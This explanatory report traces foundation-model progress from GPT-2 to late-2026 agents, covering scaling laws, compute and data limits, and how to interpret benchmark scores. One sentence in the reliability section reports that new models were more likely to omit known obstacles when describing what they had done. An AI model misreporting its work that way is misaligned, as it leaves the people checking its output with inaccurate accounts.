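# How fast foundation models are improving, how far ahead their abilities can be predicted, and why their autonomy matters for society

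## What foundation models are and how they changed after GPT-2

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, to mark a change in how people built AI. Earlier, a team that wanted to translate contracts or filter spam would usually collect examples of that task and train a model just for it. With a foundation model, the team starts with a model that somebody else has already trained and adapts it with a little extra training or just written instructions. The Stanford group warned that a flaw in the foundation model passes into everything that others build on it.

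The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a term with much the same meaning, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable foundation models at a given date are called frontier models.

### How developers train them

Training a language model starts with a very large amount of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of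 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this process over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

Models learn grammar and chemistry through training, without anyone entering the rules or facts by hand. A model that somehow encodes chemistry can better predict the next token of a chemistry textbook, and training keeps whatever lowers the error. Researchers often convert the average error into perplexity (the number e raised to that average), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens left to choose from. *AI #197*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, recently published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress.

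Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The cost of training rose with compute. AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) lists about $4,600 for GPT-2, $690,000 for GPT-3 and $50 million for GPT-4. Developers kept paying because prediction error falls in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws.

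After pretraining, a model only continues text. Developers train it further to make it useful, and the first method that worked well was reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses these judgements to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

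This method is limited by its human judges, who can only reward what looks right. For some tasks a machine can do the checking instead, by running a program's tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one. The developer has the model attempt such tasks many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed, at a scale no team of human raters could match. This probably helps explain why mathematics and coding are among the areas in which Bengio and colleagues find the clearest recent gains. They also report that improvement comes increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, though larger pretraining runs still help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, likewise credits work on both stages.

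Training on checkable tasks produced reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer. Developers can now use more computing power to let the same model work longer on each question, as well as to train a bigger model.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a sequence of actions towards a goal. AI Digest built one in 2023 by instructing GPT-4 to write a fixed phrase, followed by a computer command, whenever it was to use a tool. An ordinary program detected the phrase, ran the command, and sent the result back to GPT-4 as the next message. GPT-4 then produced another command, and the cycle repeated. The agent downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game, exploited a flaw in it, and won every round. AI Digest acknowledged that it had chosen a successful example and that agents at the time were unreliable. An agent's autonomy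 is how much it does between one human decision or check and the next.

### From GPT-2 to the agents of late 2026

In 2018 the leading language model was Google's BERT. It could classify a passage or find an answer in it, but it could not write a coherent paragraph, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026). **GPT-2**, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's main example was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which GPT-2 continued from a two-sentence opening. OpenAI noted that this took ten tries. GPT-2 could also attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for, though not well enough to compete with specialised models.

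**GPT-3** (May 2020) was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and it could pick up many tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would supply the French. Kaliaperumal notes that it still trailed systems trained specifically for language-understanding tests.

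GPT-3 was bad at following instructions. When OpenAI's staff asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned a list of similar requests, about gravity and the big bang, which was a plausible continuation of the text. Training on human feedback fixed this, first in a research model, InstructGPT, and then in **ChatGPT** (November 2022), which could also answer follow-up questions.

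According to OpenAI, **GPT-4** (March 2023) passed a simulated US bar exam that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had failed. It was also the first model that many people seriously tried to run as an agent.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. OpenAI reported that o1 solved about 11 of the 15 problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, solved fewer than two.

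During 2025 attention moved to **agents** that could find the cause of a reported bug in existing software and change the right files. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that such agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Claims since then have been much larger. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that in early tests Claude Fable 5 had done months of engineering in days, including work on a codebase of 50 million lines.

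In November an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents, which wrote, tested and checked the code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on an ordinary laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen. Another team of 1,000 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Anthropic chose these demonstrations and reported the results itself, and a prototype that starts up is still some way from a system people could depend on. Even so, the agents of 2023 could not have done anything on the scale of either project.

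In early December 2026, the frontier consists mainly of models that three US companies released within ten days of each other. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon a day later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September, scores about 57. But the order depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on an exam of multistep professional work, at a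 twentieth of the cost.

Many leading developers no longer publish parameter counts, but Alibaba still does. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters, 1,600 times as many as GPT-2. The model uses only 71 billion of them at a time. The amount of text that a model can process at once has grown about as much, from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to roughly a million in the November models.

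### Capability, reliability and use

People who argue about AI progress often mean different things by it. Capability is what a model can do under stated test conditions, reliability is how often it does the same thing when asked again, and use is how much people employ it. All three have risen since 2019, but at different speeds, and a figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

A small experiment by Kaliaperumal shows that a model can be capable of solving a problem without solving it reliably. He gave 100 grade-school maths problems to a small open model of 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2. It solved 58 on a single attempt. With four attempts per problem, at least one was right on 79. But a user with no answer key can't pick out the right attempt, and taking the most common of the four answers raised the score only to 62, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

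According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its average on a single attempt must be at least that high and could be much higher. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the average would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625. If the model instead always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, the average would be 62.5%. A business could learn which tasks to keep from a model that consistently fails the same ones, whereas any answer from the other kind of model could be wrong.

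Long tasks make this worse. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts. Real agents recover from some errors, but Bengio and colleagues report that at the start of 2026 leading systems still found it hard to recover from basic errors in longer workflows and to count the objects in an image. They call this unevenness "jagged" capability. An agent's own account of its work may not help the person checking it either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing what they had done.

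Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems by February 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Most of this use doesn't involve the most capable model on sale, and the makers steer customers away from it for everyday work. Mediasat notes that Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test the company ran. Google expects an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to remain the better choice for most software and office work, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. Thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but still mostly uses Opus 5.5, because he finds Astra a step back in many forms of usefulness.

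A capability can exist for some time before most people can use it. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without Fable's blocks on high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations it has vetted.

This history raises three questions. How fast are foundation models improving, and is their reliability improving as fast as their capability? How far ahead can anyone forecast what they will be able to do? Their prediction error falls smoothly with compute, but there is no formula for calculating from that error whether a model can build a working operating system. How will their growing autonomy affect society? A person could check a paragraph from ChatGPT in 2022 and discard it if it was wrong, but no reviewer could read everything that a thousand agents do in eight days.

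## Scaling laws and the growth of compute: what theory predicts

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they want to know beforehand how good it will be. They can partly predict this with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the prediction errors of many small models and then use to estimate the error of a much larger one. These estimates have been good enough to justify very large investments, but researchers have found it much harder to predict what a model with a given error will be able to do.

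### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, its average prediction error per token. As long as a model had enough data, each doubling of its parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whatever its starting size. Each doubling of data or compute also cut the loss by a steady percentage, and some of these trends held over a ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered.

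Under the compute formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", ten times as much compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice by building bigger models and leaving the amount of training text almost unchanged. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens.

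This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule, which makes large adjustments to the parameters early on and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model, so their results for smaller amounts of data came from the middle of long runs and were worse than a short run with a matching schedule would have given. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

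Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from a finite amount of data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

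To test the result, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
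| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss, before rounding the terms | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for finite data was about five times its penalty for finite size, so extra parameters could reduce its loss only slightly. Chinchilla's total loss was slightly lower than Gopher's, which raised the typical probability given to the correct next token from 13.6% to 14.4%. But Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

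Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from 2022, predicted that the race to add parameters would stop, and that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model to use them all at once. Both predictions look right so far, at least for models whose size is public. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is larger but uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time.

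Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The published constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The formula with its published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000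 training runs.

The new fit, with E = 1.82 and b = 0.37, supports the practical advice better than the old one did. The old constants implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own design, while the new ones imply about 20. With the new constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap about half as large as the old constants gave.

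The two fits give nearly the same losses for models that people had already trained, but differ more in how much further improvement they predict. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, the old constants give a loss of 1.81. With the new constants, no model of this kind could get below 1.82 at any scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, since the slope can change from one experimental setting to another.

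### From prediction error to ability

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. The paper compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and three-digit sums make up so little of it that a model can improve greatly at them without visibly changing the average.

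"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models by making the investment less risky, even though they can't say in advance which abilities a model will have. They may not find out afterwards either, because a test covers only what somebody thought to ask. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

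*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at this, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance. Anyone extrapolating from GPT-3's results would have wrongly concluded that scale didn't help.

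In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule. Addition tests usually give a point only when every digit is correct. When the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, scores rose gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine.

If a model must get every step of a task right, as in the earlier 100-step example, its chance of finishing is its per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps.

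| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 70% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Somebody who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no change in the success rate while per-step accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, and then a sharp increase. Small gains in accuracy therefore matter a great deal for agents, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.5% the figure is about 138.

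Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden jump in the score needn't reflect a sudden change in the model. But a business that needs the whole task done gets little from a model that is 90% accurate on each step and a lot from one that is 99% accurate. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to measure the right step, predict the model's accuracy on it, and know how often the model can recover from a mistake.

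The scoring rule doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and objected that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with gradual measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then improved. If the paper is right, loss is a better guide than the number of parameters to when an ability will appear.

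More recent work suggests that luck plays a part too. Each training run starts from random parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in that starting point. Their results on an addition task fall into two groups, even with a gradual measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows ten copies of a model at each of five sizes through training. An ability appears abruptly when a copy learns which earlier parts of the text to draw on for that task, and some copies learn this sooner than others. Larger models are more likely to succeed. On this account, scale smoothly improves the chance of acquiring the ability, but a company that trains one very large model gets only one chance. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, however, so the role of luck in frontier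 models remains uncertain.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which very small models helped to choose between training datasets. With gradual measures, the small models made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable at 0.01% of the full model's compute. But a developer making this choice only needs to know which dataset will do better, not whether the finished model will be able to run a laboratory or find a flaw in a bank's software.

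### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas describe pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can raise a model's test scores considerably without any change in pretraining compute. Two models with the same pretraining may therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

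R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘᵢ𝒹/C)ˢ)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and Rₘₐₓ is the ceiling. Cₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and s is 1. It reaches 50% at Cₘᵢ𝒹, 68% with four times that compute and 76% with sixteen times. More training of the same kind can then add only about 4 percentage points, so the developer needs a method with a higher ceiling to improve the model much further.

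The performance ceiling is hard to predict before training gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. Because most runs end long before the curve flattens, both fit the measured part of training almost perfectly, even though only the S-curve has a ceiling. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. For comparison, one method Hoffmann and colleagues used to design Chinchilla relied on experiments with less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

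Developers can also improve results by using more computation each time somebody runs a model. o1 solved about 11 of the 15 problems on the olympiad qualifying exam with one attempt at each. OpenAI reported that the average rose to 12.5 when it took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 13.9 when it used a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers. A thousandfold increase in computation therefore solved nearly three more problems. That could be worthwhile for a valuable proof but very wasteful for answering customers' emails, since the extra computation is needed for every question. Test scores are also hard to interpret unless testers report how much computation the model used.

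The method requires a way to choose the best answer. Mathematical answers are easy to compare, but when the task is to write a business plan, there may be no most common answer.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, quotes Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is an increase of several thousand times in four years. The essay says training compute grew roughly threefold a year over about fifteen years, while Epoch AI now estimates about fivefold a year for frontier models. Over four years, compute would grow 81-fold at the slower rate and 625-fold at the faster one.

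Most of this growth came from spending, because chips improved much more slowly. According to AI Digest, the cost of a training run rose about 70-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while compute rose somewhere between 27-fold and 130-fold.

Developers have also learned to get more from the same compute through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes to train an equally capable model a year later. Their estimates vary widely, from about 3 times less to about 60 times less.

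*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. To estimate how much the score rises with compute alone, it compares models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same recipe. It attributes the improvement that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of six each year, but the plausible range runs from no reduction to a factor of 50.

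Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step. Suppose better methods raise the score by 0.3 points in a year, which is about what Ho and colleagues found. Getting the same gain from more compute would take about 4.5 times as much in the Llama 2 family, where the score rises quickly with compute, and about 12 times as much in the Llama 3.1 family, where it rises slowly. Ho and colleagues had only three usable families, all from Meta with four models each, and they don't know why Llama 3.1 differs.

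Estimates also differ in what they count. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient training instead of the most capable ones, their central figure rose from six to nine. They excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Including these models will show faster progress, because a cheap model can acquire abilities that someone else spent heavily to produce. The older estimate of about three times a year was based mostly on prediction error, so it leaves out much of what later training adds.

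Effective compute is a common measure that multiplies compute by efficiency. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Using the lowest and highest estimates of efficiency growth, it would grow 15-fold or 300-fold. These figures all assume that a new method helps as much at large scale as at small scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check. Past rates may also understate current growth if AI systems are now speeding up the search for better methods.

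### Limits to about 2030

The table below shows what would happen if the compute of the largest training run kept growing from GPT-4's level until early 2030. It is a rough calculation, not a forecast. It assumes that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $50 million, that a run in 2030 lasts 300 days, and that hardware by then does eight times as much work per dollar and per watt as in 2023. The baseline for power is Nvidia's H100 chip, running at 40% of its peak speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The last column uses Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

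| Growth per year | Operations in 2030 | Power | Cost of the run | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁸ | 0.7 gigawatts | $14 billion | 380 trillion |
| 4 times | 3 × 10²⁹ | 5.5 gigawatts | $100 billion | 1,000 trillion |
| 5 times | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 26 gigawatts | $490 billion | 2,300 trillion |

A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt of power. The slowest path would need less than that, and the middle one would need the output of several power stations, which a developer might have to spread over distant sites. The fastest path would need nearly as much electricity as Britain uses on average. New power lines and large power stations often take many years to build, so fivefold annual growth probably can't last until 2030 unless hardware improves much faster than the table assumes.

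The middle path would need the equivalent of about 32 million H100 chips for most of a year, and the fastest would need about 150 million. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory those chips need, and a new factory takes years to build. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so they can't use all their chips for one training run.

In 2024, *Situational Awareness* called it very likely that a company would build a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, and plausible that one would cost more than $100 billion. A cluster can be used for several training runs and then to serve paying customers, which makes the spending easier to justify, but investors would still have to believe that the next model will earn back its cost. A fall in prices or one disappointing model could stop the growth in compute well before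 a shortage of electricity does.

**Data** is the closest limit, at least for training on human text. According to Situational Awareness, Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, holds more than 100 trillion tokens, but only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Even the slowest path would require a model to read all 30 trillion about 13 times. Research cited in the essay suggests that further repetition brings almost no benefit after about 16 readings.

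Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much limited data raises a model's loss. For a model that reads 30 trillion tokens once, the increase is 0.07 with the original constants and 0.02 with the corrected ones, and adding parameters cannot remove it. How much this matters depends on which abilities a model would gain if its loss fell by those last few hundredths, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

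Developers can partly get around the shortage of text by generating it with other models, by training on images and video, or by having models practise on tasks that a computer can check. For these tasks, a program can produce new problems and test the answers without more human writing. Running out of text needn't stop the growth of compute, but it gives developers a reason to move more compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. There, researchers have so far extrapolated reliably over only about one doubling of compute.

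## Test scores from 2019 to 2026

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a finished model can do. Scores on the best-known benchmarks have risen quickly since 2019, but they are hard to turn into a rate of progress. The best models soon score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Developers then move to a harder test, where scores start again near zero.

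### How long hard tests have lasted

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a standard test of language understanding was GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 80.5 on it in October 2018, and Meta's RoBERTa scored 88.5 nine months later. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE could tell leading models apart for about two years, and MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, for about four. Harder tests followed:

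| Benchmark | Early best score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 91.8% (o1, December 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 49% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 97% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam: specialist academic questions | under 10% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
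| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar puzzle games | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two scores in each row aren't always comparable. The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from models working without tools, while Fable 5.2 had tools. Its 74.2% is Anthropic's own figure, reported by TecAdmin. The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which adds that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that had defeated every AI model. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its launch.

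Kaliaperumal concludes that benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster. His estimates of how long each one lasted support this only weakly, since they are two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and about two for SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath Tier 4 is better evidence, because it was designed to be extremely difficult and still lasted little more than a year. But a benchmark's lifetime also depends on how hard its questions are and how much effort developers put into that kind of task, so it is a poor measure of general progress.

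Developers now report scores on newer tests that leave more room for improvement. In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software test, and the company's September model, Opus 5.5, scored 62.3%. On AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. These tests are useful for ranking current models, but not for measuring progress since GPT-2.

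### Why raw scores mislead

A benchmark measures differences well only in the middle of its range. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, so the test would show no progress between them. Near the top of the range, large improvements look small. A model that goes from 94% to 97% gains only three points but fails half as often.

Odds, the number of successes per failure, make these changes easier to compare. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about one success per failure in October 2024 to about 32 in July 2026. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 scores from this period and found that the odds grew about 5.8-fold a year. Some of these scores came from the models' developers and others from independent testers, so part of the growth may reflect differences in how they ran the test.

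**Faulty questions** also distort the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a bug in real software and is graded on tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

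These two faults together make high scores hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden test requires a function name that the problem never mentions. A model that has memorized the original programmer's repair will pass, but one that works out its own correct repair will probably fail. A flawed test may still accept some correct repairs, so a model could score above 84% without having memorized any. But some of the rise from 84% to 97% could come from memory instead of skill.

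Errors in a test can also hide progress, because a model loses marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model could still have scored 58%, so the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

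Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%. On Witness, an independent puzzle benchmark, Opus 5 scored within the margin of error of two rivals. Kaliaperumal thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, although the two tests may require different skills.

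**The test harness** can affect a score as much as the model does. A harness is the program that shows a model each task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses.

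The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The two headline figures also used different amounts of reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large when the effort is the same:

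| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning raised Astra's score with the Standard harness and lowered the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. Extra reasoning didn't show much benefit with the other harness because scores were already near the maximum. Memory had also made a large difference to an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

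The Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers, and the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do when it has a good memory. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mistakenly mixes the two and gives a gain of 92 points in about two months. With ARC Prize's own harness, the gain was about 55 points.

### Joining many tests into one scale

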